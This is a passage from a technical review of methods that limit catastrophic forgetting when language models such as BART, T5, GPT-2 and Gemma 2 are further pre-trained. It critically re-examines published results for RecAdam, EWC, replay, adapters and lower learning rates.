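When k is so small that λ stays at 0.5, RecAdam halves each of Adam's steps on the new task as well as applying the penalty, so part of the benefit could come from the smaller steps. A run with γ = 0 and the same λ(t) would show how much, and a run with a constant penalty at full step size would show whether the schedule adds anything.

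### Forgetting inferred from summaries

All the evidence for forgetting in AdaptSum comes from summary scores after fine-tuning. *Multi-domain Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice* (Demeter, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the AdaptSum results imply that the models get worse outside the new field, but that Yu and colleagues did not measure by how much.

Demeter and colleagues fine-tuned BART on one field at a time and then tested it on others. ROUGE-2 averaged 17.3 on the field used for training and 7.5 elsewhere. Models trained for one kind of summary evidently do poorly on other kinds, but this comparison doesn't measure forgetting. Without scores from before the training, we can't tell whether BART lost an ability or never had it.

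They also give a reason not to read too much into differences of a point or less. BART models trained separately for each field scored higher on ROUGE-2 than a single model trained on a mixture of fields, 17.3 to 15.7, a lead twice the size of RecAdam's gain with SDPT. But when three of the researchers rated summaries of 60 documents, they preferred the mixed model's, which they found more informative and easier to read. They rated its summary as more informative than the human-written one for 18 documents, compared with 5 for the separate models. However, the raters often disagreed with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier ratings.

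Forgetting can be measured directly in a BART model. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) fine-tuned BART0, a version of BART trained on many tasks, to correct its errors one after another, then retested it on examples from its earlier training. Without replay, exact match on those examples fell by 9.3%. A similar test for AdaptSum would measure BART's loss in reconstructing corrupted general text before and after the second stage, with and without RecAdam. Retesting the model on a task outside the new field would show whether any change in that loss affects what it can do.

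## RecAdam in T5's continued pre-training on news

In *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021) tested forgetting directly, which the AdaptSum study did not do. They continued T5's pre-training on recent news, using RecAdam and several other methods, and tested the model on old facts straight afterwards.

### The news corpus and the tests

This version of T5 had 737 million weights. In the first stage, it was trained on C4, a collection of web pages from April 2019, and then on Wikipedia as of May 2020. For the second stage, Jang and colleagues collected 221,779 news articles published between May 2020 and April 2021, about 168 million tokens. The model was trained on the articles four times over, in 25,000 steps. The objective was a variant of T5's usual gap-filling, with the gaps placed on names and dates to train the model to recall facts.

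The tests follow LAMA (Language Model Analysis), an earlier set of fill-in-the-blank sentences for testing a language model's knowledge. The metric is exact match.

| Test | Sentences | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging facts (InvariantLAMA) | 17,474 | iPod Touch is produced by ____ | Apple |
| Updated facts (UpdatedLAMA) | 924 | ____ is the prime minister of England | Boris Johnson (before: Theresa May) |
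| New facts (NewLAMA) | 797 | Tesla invested ____ in the digital currency bitcoin | 1.5 billion |

The unchanging facts fall into 28 kinds that later events should not alter, such as birthplaces and native languages. For the other two tests, paid workers wrote sentences from the news articles, and experts searched C4 for the answers. A sentence counted as updated if C4 had a different, older answer, and as new if C4 had none. NewLAMA-Easy is a larger, less strictly checked set of new facts, with 11,177 sentences.

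### Facts forgotten per fact gained

Jang and colleagues combine the three scores into one ratio, which they call FUAR (forgotten / (updated + acquired) ratio):

FUAR = drop on unchanging facts / (gain on updated facts + gain on new facts)

If a score moves the other way, its drop or gain counts as zero. A model that forgets nothing gets 0, and one that loses as many percentage points as it gains gets 1, so lower is better. RecAdam's model fell from 24.17 to 13.20 on unchanging facts and rose from 1.62 to 12.55 on updated ones. On new facts it reached 4.02, from a starting score that the published ratios put at about 1.9. Its ratio is therefore

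FUAR = (24.17 − 13.20) / ((12.55 − 1.62) + (4.02 − 1.9)) = 10.97 / 13.05 = 0.84

Jang and colleagues describe this ratio as the number of old facts a model forgets for each new or updated fact it learns. That holds only if the tests are the same size, because the ratio compares percentages. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't mean that the model knows more than before. RecAdam's model lost about 1,900 correct answers on the unchanging facts and gained about 120 on the other two tests.

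### A better ratio with almost the same forgetting

| | Unchanging facts | Updated facts | New facts | FUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second stage | 24.17 | 1.62 | about 1.9 | |
| Plain training | 12.89 | 10.17 | 3.77 | 1.08 |
| RecAdam | 13.20 | 12.55 | 4.02 | 0.84 |
| Mix-review | 13.92 | 6.49 | 2.89 | 1.74 |
| LoRA | 16.58 | 12.77 | 4.52 | 0.55 |
| Two adapters | 19.59 | 12.34 | 5.03 | 0.33 |
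| Added encoder | 20.29 | 12.66 | 4.65 | 0.28 |

Plain training cut the model's score on unchanging facts by 11.28 points, nearly half. RecAdam reduced that loss by 0.31 points, or less than 3%. The result was similar when partly correct answers received credit, with the score falling from 24.88 to 13.11 under plain training and to 13.39 under RecAdam.

Nearly all of RecAdam's large improvement in ratio over plain training comes from learning more. If RecAdam had forgotten as much as plain training did, its ratio would still have been 0.86. The extra learning is mainly 22 more correct answers out of 924 on the updated facts. It is not obvious why a pull toward the old weights should help a model replace old facts. The gain might be due to chance, or to the choice of optimiser, since Jang and colleagues list Adafactor for their training runs and RecAdam is a variant of Adam.

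The paper mentions no repeat runs for T5, but two plain runs on a smaller corpus give some idea of the variation between runs. With what the paper describes as the same settings, they scored 11.86 and 11.19 on unchanging facts. That difference is twice RecAdam's gain in the main run.

With Mix-review, the replay method from the dialogue experiments, the model forgot slightly less than with RecAdam but learned far less, so Mix-review has the worst ratio of forgetting to learning. The replayed data here was Wikipedia. Jang and colleagues warn that a model trained on old and recent text together may not give the recent answer, especially if there is much more old text. Replay is therefore poorly suited to cases where some old knowledge should change.

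### Methods that freeze the encoder

The best results come from methods that add weights to the model:

- **LoRA** freezes a weight matrix and trains two much smaller matrices, whose product it adds to the frozen one.
- **Adapters** are new layers that developers train alongside the frozen ones. Here each adapter has the form of one ordinary Transformer layer.
- **The added encoder** is a small, randomly initialised encoder that runs beside the frozen original. The model adds the outputs of the two together before the decoder reads them.

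LoRA and adapters normally freeze all the original weights. Jang and colleagues froze only those in T5's encoder, about 335 million, and kept training the decoder, because this gave a better balance between remembering and learning. Freezing amounts to an infinitely strong penalty that never fades, and it holds the encoder's original weights at θ* throughout the run. The decoder has no penalty in these methods, whereas RecAdam applies the same penalty to both the encoder and the decoder.

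The three methods prevented a third to two-thirds of the loss on unchanging facts, and they matched or exceeded plain training's gains on the other two tests. No run froze the encoder without adding weights, so it is unclear how much the new weights contribute. LoRA enlarged the model by only about 0.1%, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from freezing the encoder.

The model with the added encoder grows by 36 million weights at every update, which is a drawback when a developer updates it repeatedly.

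### A penalty for the first 5% of the run

Jang and colleagues chose their RecAdam settings from the same options that Chen and colleagues used for BERT. They do not report which t0 and k they selected, but even the slowest combination (t0 = 1,000 and k = 0.05) removes most of the penalty early in training. λ(t) passes 0.99 at about step 1,092, 4.4% of the way through the main run. The penalty still has some effect then, but in the earlier one-weight example it had almost none by 230 steps after t0, which here would be step 1,230, or 4.9% of the run.

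Jang and colleagues do not discuss this, but their settings imply that the main run tested only a brief penalty at the start of training. For at least 95% of the run, nothing held the weights near θ*. The score of 13.20 is therefore good evidence that a brief penalty preserves almost nothing in a long second stage, but hardly any evidence about a penalty that stays on. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, had included values of k that keep the penalty active for a whole run.

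The penalty also applied during the part of training when it was least needed. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 2,500 steps, or 10% of training. If RecAdam followed this schedule, the learning rate was only about half its maximum when the penalty disappeared.

The learning rate used for RecAdam is unclear. Jang and colleagues give 0.001 for continued pre-training, 50 times the rate for BERT-base, and list no separate value for RecAdam. Their published code takes the learning rate from a separate configuration file for each method, so RecAdam's may have been different.

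A learning rate of 0.001 could be unstable with γ = 5,000, even if it multiplies the penalty, as in the calculations for BERT. At the full rate, each early step would multiply a weight's distance from θ* by 1 − 0.001 × 5,000 = −4. The distance shrinks only if the learning rate is below 0.0004.

The gradual rise in the learning rate may have prevented this in the main run. If the rise was linear, the rate reached 0.0004 at step 1,000, and by then the penalty would have started to weaken even with the largest t0. Jang and colleagues also did shorter runs of 5,000 and 2,500 steps, where the rate would have reached 0.0004 by steps 200 and 100 respectively. In those runs, the larger values of t0 would have made training unstable.

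### Smaller corpora and successive updates

For the shorter runs, Jang and colleagues took a random tenth of the news articles and split it by date into two halves. They trained T5 on the whole tenth for 5,000 steps, on the earlier half for 2,500 steps, or on the earlier half and then the later half for 2,500 steps each. Every run made eight passes through its corpus. They measured learning with matching parts of NewLAMA-Easy and left updated facts out of FUAR for these runs.

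| | Whole tenth: unchanging facts | FUAR | Earlier half: unchanging facts | FUAR | Both halves in turn: unchanging facts | FUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 11.86 | 1.53 | 9.68 | 1.22 | 9.40 | 1.06 |
| RecAdam | 11.85 | 2.01 | 11.78 | 1.06 | 7.25 | 1.48 |
| Mix-review | 14.36 | 1.97 | 16.13 | 1.12 | 13.20 | 1.47 |
| LoRA | 14.26 | 0.87 | 14.75 | 0.78 | 13.25 | 0.84 |
| Added encoder | 16.40 | 0.73 | 17.08 | 0.69 | 14.66 | 0.87 |

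On unchanging facts, RecAdam scored the same as plain training after the whole tenth, 2.10 points higher after the earlier half, and 2.15 points lower after both halves. Including its 0.31-point gain in the main run, RecAdam's average advantage is 0.06 points. Every other method in the table scored higher than plain training in every run.

On the whole tenth, RecAdam has a worse ratio than plain training only because it learned less. The published scores are consistent with test sets of 529 and 201 sentences for the two halves of the news. If the test sets were that size, RecAdam got 12 fewer answers right than plain training, which accounts for the difference between the ratios of 2.01 and 1.53. A late start may have contributed, since with t0 = 1,000 the model would hardly have begun to learn in the first fifth of the run.

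RecAdam's result after two updates is less likely to be a sampling error, because the test of unchanging facts is large. During the second update, RecAdam's score fell from 11.78 to 7.25, while the score for plain training fell only from 9.68 to 9.40.

One possible reason is that θ*, the weights the penalty pulls toward, changed between updates. Jang and colleagues do not say whether the second update used the original T5 weights or those from the end of the first update. A strong pull toward the original weights would have erased what the model learned from the earlier half of the news. Yet after both updates, RecAdam's model scored 14.56 on that news, about the same as plain training (14.37) and well above the original model (8.69). So the penalty probably pulled toward the weights from the end of the first update, when the model had already lost half of the old facts. That would explain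 why RecAdam failed to restore those facts, but not why it lost more old facts than plain training did.

### Repeated data

With plain training, the shorter runs caused more forgetting than the longer ones. The score on unchanging facts was 12.89 after 25,000 steps on all the news, 11.86 after 5,000 steps on a tenth of it, and 9.68 after 2,500 steps on the earlier half of that tenth. The 25,000-step run made four passes over its text, while the shorter runs made eight, so Jang and colleagues conclude that seeing the same text repeatedly is a critical cause of forgetting.

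The number of passes cannot be the whole explanation, because the two shorter runs made the same number and still differ by more than two points. A smaller corpus also covers fewer subjects, so training on it may specialise the weights more narrowly. Separating the two causes would require varying the number of passes through a single corpus while keeping the learning-rate schedule comparable.

Splitting the training into two updates also made forgetting worse. Plain training ended at 9.40 with two updates and 11.86 with one, although both schedules took 5,000 steps in total. Jang and colleagues suggest that restarting the learning-rate schedule at each update may be one reason.

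### Lowering the learning rate instead

Jang and colleagues also trained T5 on the same tenth of the news at several learning rates. They tested its knowledge of new facts on the matching part of NewLAMA-Easy, where the original model scored 8.9.

| | Learning rate | Unchanging facts | New facts | FUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.00001 | 19.15 | 13.56 | 1.08 |
| Plain training | 0.0001 | 17.45 | 15.21 | 1.06 |
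| Plain training | 0.0005 | 14.88 | 15.89 | 1.33 |
| Plain training | 0.001 | 11.19 | 18.77 | 1.32 |
| Two adapters | 0.0001 | 19.93 | 14.93 | 0.70 |
| Two adapters | 0.001 | 16.46 | 19.59 | 0.72 |

Like a uniform penalty, a lower learning rate reduces both forgetting and learning, but it was much more effective than RecAdam. On this corpus, RecAdam scored 11.85 on unchanging facts and 16.46 and 13.93 on the two halves of the new facts. Plain training at a learning rate of 0.0001 learned about as much (15.21) but scored 17.45 on unchanging facts. Lowering the learning rate therefore preserved 5.6 points more of the old knowledge than RecAdam, without a penalty or an extra copy of the weights.

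This comparison is somewhat unfair to RecAdam, because Jang and colleagues did not test it at several learning rates. It still shows that a penalty needs to outperform plain training at a well-chosen learning rate, as EWC did in translation, not just at one fixed rate.

Adapters do meet this standard. At both learning rates, they kept more old facts than plain training did and learned about as many new ones, so their benefit doesn't come just from changing the model less.

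### Forgetting that fine-tuning hides

Jang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models from the main run on the 11 datasets of KILT, a benchmark of tasks that require knowledge from Wikipedia. The same models therefore have both a direct measure of forgetting and a final task score.

After fine-tuning, the model that had lost nearly half of its score on unchanging facts did almost as well as the original. On TriviaQA, exact match was 28.38 for the original model and 26.51 after plain training on the news. On FEVER, a claim-checking task, accuracy fell from 80.39 to 78.02. The exception was zsRE, whose test questions ask about kinds of fact absent from its training examples. The score fell from 4.40 to 2.04 with plain training, and to 2.58 with RecAdam.

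Jang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have restored some of the old knowledge, and that overlap between training and test questions may have helped too. Much of the knowledge may also have still been in the model, and training on a year of news may have changed how it completes short, encyclopedia-style sentences. The dialogue models of He and colleagues also scored very differently on news-style and conversational prompts.

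In all three cases, forgetting of this size might not show up in final task scores such as AdaptSum's. RecAdam made little difference on KILT either. It beat plain training on six datasets and did worse on five, and the average difference was less than 0.1 points.

### T5 on a stream of facts

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Knowledge Learning for Language Models*, tested many of the same methods while training the model on each item only once. They turned entries from the database Wikidata, dated 2019 to 2023, into short sentences, trained T5 on them in order, and asked it questions about them during training. They used two streams of sentences, one with many repeated facts and one with each fact appearing only once.

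| Exact match | Plain training | RecAdam | Mix-review | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 222 million weights, repeated facts | 21.41 | 20.48 | 23.26 | 16.42 |
| 222 million weights, no repeats | 15.09 | 14.03 | 15.38 | 14.53 |
| 737 million weights, no repeats | 16.19 | 14.85 | 16.18 | 17.17 |

RecAdam did worse than plain training in all three comparisons. Wu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy on one period's questions changed after the model trained on the next period. They state that regularisation methods, their term for RecAdam and knowledge distillation, limited forgetting best. Their figures support this only for distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one. Accuracy fell by 2.82 points per period with distillation, against 4.18 with plain training and 4.48 with RecAdam. However, the model trained with distillation also learned very little, with an exact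 match score of only 7.09.

This measure covers facts from the stream, not facts from T5's original training. If θ* was the original T5 weights, RecAdam's penalty would not protect what the model learned during the stream and would tend to undo it. The penalty may also have been very brief. Wu and colleagues list no values for γ, k or t0, but the stream without repeats has 1.9 million sentences, or about 240,000 steps at their batch size of eight. With the settings for BERT, the penalty would be gone within the first 1% of those steps.

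RecAdam beat plain training only when Wu and colleagues gave every method the same limited computing time and discarded any data a method could not process in that time. Exact match was then 10.05 for RecAdam and 7.48 for plain training. This is odd, because their other figures imply that plain training processes about 20% more tokens per second than RecAdam, so it should have processed more of the stream. RecAdam also forgot more under the time limit, losing 2.86 points per period compared with 0.84 for plain training. It scored higher because it learned more, as in Jang and colleagues' main run.

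### Giving important weights more protection

None of these T5 experiments tested a penalty that depends on each weight's importance. Jang and colleagues ruled out such penalties because estimating importance for the first stage would require large-scale pre-training that few people can repeat, and because researchers cannot yet tell where a language model stores particular knowledge.

Importance estimates are more practical when the developer controls the earlier training too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Seq2seq Language Generation*, trained encoder-decoder models on several domains in turn, for paraphrasing and dialogue replies. Their method, RMR_DSE, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier domains. It also estimates how far the model's internal representations of text shift between domains and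 compensates for the shift.

Li and colleagues report that RMR_DSE greatly reduced forgetting and beat the best existing methods by a considerable margin on both tasks. This agrees with EWC's success in the translation experiments. But the improvement comes from the penalty and the compensation together, so the results don't show how much the importance weighting achieves alone. The method also depends on information from the earlier tasks, which someone who downloads a finished T5 may not have.

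## Decoder-only models: whether a penalty stops forgetting or only slows it

Researchers have tried RecAdam on GPT-2, a small decoder-only model from 2019, and EWC on larger ones.

### RecAdam on GPT-2

In *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models*, Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell (2024) trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia as of January 2019, then updated it one year at a time. Each update was one pass through the articles and sentences that editors had added or changed that year.

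After the updates for 2020 and 2021, they measured the model's perplexity on a missing phrase in three sets of sentences. The first set covers subjects that appear in every year's data, so it tests whether the model kept old knowledge. The second covers subjects new that year. The third covers facts that change, such as which office Joe Biden holds.

| Model and update | Training | Familiar subjects | New subjects | Changed facts |
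|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million weights, 2020 | Before the update | 55.26 | 62.59 | 80.51 |
| | Plain | 64.13 | 72.42 | 83.39 |
| | RecAdam | 57.55 | 64.60 | 76.67 |
| 110 million weights, 2021 | Before the updates | 55.26 | 66.16 | 82.60 |
| | Plain | 67.18 | 77.70 | 86.34 |
| | RecAdam | 64.42 | 73.34 | 92.26 |
| 770 million weights, 2020 | Before the update | 30.90 | 41.39 | 62.99 |
| | Plain | 34.79 | 43.97 | 56.72 |
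| | RecAdam | 34.78 | 43.92 | 57.34 |

RecAdam's result on the first block is one of its best on any generative model. Plain training raised perplexity on familiar subjects by 8.87, and RecAdam prevented 74% of that rise. But it prevented only 23% of the rise after the second update, and almost none in the larger model.

Even the good result should be read with caution, because plain training made the small model worse on all three sets, including the new subjects it was meant to learn about. Almost any method that limited the update would have looked better. The model did better with no update than with RecAdam on both familiar and new subjects. RecAdam's real gain in 2020 was on the changed facts.

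Fernandez and colleagues instead proposed freezing the layers whose gradients on sentences about changed facts were smaller than average. With otherwise plain training, the small model's perplexity on familiar subjects was 57.75 after the first update and 57.83 after the second, so the benefit lasted. Adding RecAdam lowered these figures by only 0.20 and 0.14.

In *TemporalWiki*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained the larger GPT-2 on Wikipedia as of August 2021, then on the changes in each of the next four months, for about 12,000 steps per month. They tested it on facts from Wikidata, sorted by whether they changed that month. The perplexities are very high because each test strings together a subject, a relation and an object without forming a sentence.

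| Update | Unchanged facts: no update | Plain | RecAdam | Changed facts: no update | Plain | RecAdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 386 | 409 | 358 | 365 | 284 | 253 |
| October | 357 | 410 | 376 | 416 | 337 | 307 |
| November | 351 | 465 | 439 | 421 | 368 | 338 |
| December | 357 | 392 | 401 | 452 | 365 | 357 |

RecAdam beat plain training on changed facts every month. On unchanged facts, its lead shrank from 13% to 8% and then 6%, and by December it was 2% behind. An update took about 4 hours with RecAdam, compared with 2.5 hours for plain training.

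Jang and colleagues used RecAdam's original settings, so the penalty lost 99% of its weight within the first 9% of each update. Such a brief penalty seems unlikely to have protected old facts directly. In September, RecAdam's model did better on unchanged facts than the model with no update, which less forgetting alone can't explain. Some of the gain probably came from a gentler start to training, or from other differences between the optimisers.

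RecAdam's advantage also faded with T5 when the news corpus came in two parts. RecAdam was ahead after the first update but behind after the second.

### EWC on larger models

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) report the clearest positive result for a weight penalty on a decoder-only model in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*. They trained Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, on a tenth of the Lithuanian text in a large web corpus. They had no access to Gemma's training data, so they estimated each weight's importance from MMLU, a public set of exam questions. Jang and colleagues had ruled out importance estimates for T5 partly because they require the original pre-training, and using MMLU is an easy way to avoid that requirement.

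Without EWC, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell, often below its starting level. EWC reduced the drop in English accuracy on all seven and kept English perplexity close to the original. It also improved Lithuanian accuracy on five of them, so it did more than stop the model from changing. One of the seven, MMLU, was also used to estimate parameter importance, but the other six were not.

The team tried five penalty strengths, from 100 to 10¹². Preserving the model's skill at school mathematics required a strength above 10⁶. Its Lithuanian answers began to lose fluency at around 10⁹, and at 10¹² training hardly changed the model. The team did not compare EWC with a uniform penalty, replay or a lower learning rate. In the T5 experiments, a lower learning rate alone preserved much more than RecAdam did, so it may have provided part of EWC's benefit here too.

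In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on a much larger scale. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion weights on web pages from May 2013, then updated them 113 times, once for each later month up to July 2024. The table shows the larger model's average loss minus that of a model trained on all the months together, so lower is better. These runs used 440 billion tokens in total.

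| | Earlier months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Lower peak learning rate at each update | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Half of each update from earlier months | 0.007 | 0.007 |

EWC removed a third of the excess loss on earlier months and replay removed 91%, and both hurt performance on the current month by about the same amount. Lowering the learning rate from one update to the next did nearly as well as EWC on earlier months and better on the current one. In runs half as long, EWC did better on the current month than lowering the learning rate.

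The effect of EWC depended on the kind of text. On answers from a mathematics forum, it improved the loss for both older and current material. On programming questions and the documentation of PyTorch, a fast-changing software library, both EWC and replay made the model worse, because old text about these subjects is often out of date and remembering it is harmful.

### A theory of how facts are lost

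Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* that penalties like EWC change how fast a model forgets but not where it ends up. They argue that replay does change the end point.

They derive this from a Transformer with a single layer, which reads a sentence such as "John's major was" and predicts the answer. Each token s has a weight y(o,s) for every possible answer o, which measures how strongly that token supports that answer. The model multiplies these weights by the attention z(s) that it pays to each token, adds them up, and converts the totals into probabilities. With a penalty, each training step changes a weight by

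Δy(o,s) = η · z(s) · n(s) · [c(o) − p(o)] − η · γ · F(o,s) · [y(o,s) − y*(o,s)]

Here η is the learning rate and n(s) is the number of times token s occurs in the sentence. c(o) is 1 if o is the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and p(o) is the probability the model gives to o. The rest of the formula is the penalty, where γ is its strength, F(o,s) is the weight's importance, and y*(o,s) is the weight's value at the end of the first stage.

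Without the penalty, the weight changes average out to zero only when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs in the new text. The loss in this simplified model is convex in these weights, so training cannot get stuck at a worse solution. Training therefore reaches the frequencies of the new text from any starting weights, and the model retains nothing of the old frequencies.

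Because of the factor n(s), a token's weights don't change if it never occurs in the new text. Forgetting in this model therefore happens through tokens that the old and new text share, such as common first names and standard phrases.

Replay changes the frequencies. If 10% of the training text is old, the end point is a mixture in which the old frequencies have a weight of 10%. Wang and colleagues add that replay increases the random fluctuations near the end of training, which help the model remember old facts.

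Wang and colleagues accept that the penalty pulls the end point toward the old weights wherever the importance value F is substantial. But the probability of an answer depends on how its support compares with that of every other answer, so to keep what a token contributes to old facts, the penalty has to hold that token's weights for all possible answers. They consider this unrealistic, because a model that stores many facts cannot have so many important weights for each token.

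A small calculation, not taken from the paper, illustrates this. It assumes a first name with an attention weight of 1 and only two possible majors. After training on the old text, the name has a support of 3 for mathematics and 0 for law, which gives mathematics a probability of 95%. In the new text, 95% of the people with this name study law.

| Penalty | Final support for mathematics | Final support for law | Final probability of mathematics |
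|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 2.97 | 5% |
| On the mathematics weight only, at any strength | 3.00 | 5.94 | 5% |
| On both weights, γF = 0.1 | 0.96 | 2.04 | 25% |
| On both weights, γF = 1 | 2.24 | 0.76 | 81% |

In the second row, the penalty keeps the mathematics weight exactly at its old value, but the model still forgets because the unprotected law weight grows until law overtakes mathematics. A stronger penalty doesn't prevent this.

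EWC produces something close to this second row when there are many possible answers. In this model, the importance of a weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the old model assigned to the answer. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.0475 for an answer with a 95% probability, but only 0.0005 for one with a 1 in 2,000 probability. EWC therefore hardly protects the weights of unlikely answers, which are the weights that the new text raises.

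Because 0.0005 is not zero, a large enough γ would hold even those weights, but it would hold the important ones about 100 times as firmly and might stop the model from learning. We can't tell from the equations alone whether a penalty becomes strong enough to preserve the old facts before it blocks the new ones.

### Testing EWC on invented biographies

Wang and colleagues tested their theory on two full-size, multi-layer architectures, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. In ordinary text it is hard to know which facts the model has already seen, so they invented 120,000 people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, major and employer. The models learned about 100,000 of them in the first stage and the other 20,000 in the second. Each person had five training biographies, assembled from 100 sentence templates per attribute, and three more for testing.

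The table shows how often the model got the first token of the answer right and, for the new people, how often it got the whole answer right. Before the second stage, first-token accuracy on the old people was 94.7% for Pythia and 95.1% for Qwen.

| EWC strength γ | Pythia: old people | New people | New, whole answer | Qwen: old people | New people | New, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
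| 0 | 9.1 | 94.3 | 68.5 | 25.2 | 95.4 | 65.2 |
| 10⁶ | 9.0 | 93.2 | 39.5 | 23.2 | 95.2 | 39.7 |
| 10⁷ | 9.1 | 92.7 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 93.4 | 18.6 |
| 10⁸ | 8.7 | 93.2 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 95.2 | 10.0 |

The curves recorded during training show that EWC slowed forgetting at first, and more so at higher strengths. By the end of training, it had not reduced forgetting, which fits the theory. In this experiment, the stronger penalties also cut whole-answer accuracy on the new people from more than 65% to between 10% and 19%, and Qwen lost more of the old facts than it did without EWC.

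Wang and colleagues stopped each run once first-token accuracy on the new people passed a threshold of at least 90%. The table therefore compares forgetting at roughly equal first-token learning, which matters more in practice than the end point, but it can't show where the weights would have settled. A strong penalty may have needed more steps to reach the threshold, giving the model more time to forget the old facts. That might be why Qwen did worse with EWC.

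The equation describes ordinary gradient descent, but the tested models were trained with AdamW. When the penalty is part of the loss, as it is in the paper's formula, AdamW rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest, so a γ of 10⁸ won't necessarily pull 100 times as hard as one of 10⁶.

One plausible reason that EWC fails so completely here, but worked for Gemma and for translation, is that the old and new material interfere with each other more. The biographies use the same names, templates and kinds of answer in both stages, and the models must memorise 100,000 new facts. Lithuanian text shares much less with English exam questions, so Gemma may have learned it largely through weights that its English skills didn't need. The Gemma tests also required much less new learning. If this is right, the theory describes a hard case for penalties, and importance-weighted penalties can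 still work where the overlap is smaller.

### Replay on the same biographies

Wang and colleagues tested replay with real biographies from the first stage and with text written by the model itself. The table shows Qwen's first-token accuracy on people from the first stage. Accuracy on the new people stayed above 95% throughout.

| Replay text | 33% of training text | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
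| One real biography of every old person | 95.1 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Two real biographies of half the old people | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Generated with LAMOL | 67.2 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| Generated with STOC | 68.5 | 68.3 | 64.7 |

With no replay the score was 25.2%, so 10% real text prevented nearly all of the forgetting.

In the second row, half of the old people never appeared again, but the model still scored 82.8% overall. Even if it was right about everyone in the replayed half, it must have scored at least 65% on the people who never reappeared. Replay therefore also protects facts that it does not repeat. This fits the theory, because every old biography helps restore the old frequencies of names and phrases that many people share.

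Developers who lack the original text can ask the model to write a substitute. LAMOL, an earlier method, prompts the model with a special token. Wang and colleagues propose STOC (Selecting Tokens via attentiOn Contribution), which takes its prompts from the new data:

1. The original model reads a new training example, and STOC averages the attention each token receives across all layers.
2. A sliding window picks out short snippets with high attention.
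3. The original model continues each snippet, and the result becomes replay text. An optional filter removes near-duplicates.

The reasoning comes from another part of the theory, in which tokens that narrow down the answer attract more attention. A snippet containing such tokens should prompt the model to write specific facts. Those facts will share words with the new data, which makes them the most likely to be forgotten.

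For Pythia, choosing the snippets this way made a large difference. When half of the training text was replay, first-token accuracy on the old people was 55.9% with STOC, 21.0% with LAMOL and 19.0% with randomly chosen snippets. With 10% replay, STOC's accuracy fell to 22.0%, but also freezing the first six layers raised it to 44.8%. For Qwen, as the table shows, STOC beat LAMOL by only one to three points, and both were far behind real text.

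They also trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on a billion tokens of legal text. On the non-law subjects of MMLU, it scored 22.5% after plain training, 38.9% with LAMOL and 40.2% with STOC. MMLU questions have four options, so plain training left the model no better than guessing. STOC also had the best score on the law questions, 30.9% against 24.4% for plain training. The comparison omits the model's score before the legal training, so it doesn't show how much general knowledge the model still lost with STOC.

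Generated replay can be useful even when it is inaccurate. Wang and colleagues print samples for one question-answering dataset that include a question about an apparently imaginary Philippine mountain goat, yet replay of this kind raised the model's score on old knowledge from 34.6% to 37.5%.

### Why RecAdam ends up in the same place

Wang and colleagues did not test RecAdam, and their argument doesn't apply to it directly, because RecAdam's penalty is uniform and has no importance values that could be near zero. In the first-name example, a uniform penalty corresponds to the last two rows of the table, where mathematics keeps a probability of 25% or 81%. A uniform penalty that stays constant therefore moves the end point, but it also keeps the model from fully learning the new frequencies.

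RecAdam loses this advantage because it fades the penalty out. As λ(t) approaches 1, the settings in the last two rows of the table become the same as in the first, and mathematics falls to 5%. The minimum likewise moved all the way to the new solution in the one-weight example from the description of RecAdam. In Wang and colleagues' theory, EWC fails because it leaves some weights free throughout training, whereas RecAdam frees all of them partway through.

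RecAdam also fixes in advance when the penalty is released. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization*, criticise RecAdam and similar penalties for this, because a preset schedule cannot respond to how far the model has drifted. λ(t) reaches 0.99 at the same step however much the model has forgotten.

Even a constant penalty may only slow forgetting when a developer updates the model repeatedly. In the experiments on monthly web pages, EWC pulled the weights toward their values after the previous month, not toward those from 2013. If a penalty lets a weight move halfway from its old value of 2 to the new optimum of 6, and each update resets the reference point, the weight goes to 4, then 5, then 5.5. The penalty limits each update, but repeated updates eventually bring the weight close to 6, where plain training would have put it. This may partly explain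 why EWC removed only a third of the excess loss over 113 updates. Keeping the original weights as the reference point would avoid this drift but, as with T5, could undo what the model had learned since.

### When many solutions fit the new data

The argument so far assumes that training has a single end point and runs long enough to reach it. Real models have many more weights than the single-layer model, so many different settings of those weights may fit the new data equally well, and some preserve more old knowledge than others. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches an end point, so a method that only slows forgetting is useful if it slows forgetting more than it slows learning.

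Marek and colleagues have evidence that models can reach the same loss on new data with different amounts of forgetting, depending on the path training takes. They trained models with 6 million weights on English until the loss reached a fixed value, then on Spanish until it reached that same value, using different learning rates. The models trained on Spanish at a lower rate kept more of their English. Below a certain rate, however, further reductions made training proportionally longer without reducing forgetting.

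RecAdam could therefore help somewhat, because λ(t) shrinks Adam's updates early in training. But the updates return to full size once λ(t) is near 1, which happens within about 1,100 steps with the original settings. A low learning rate keeps the updates small throughout training.

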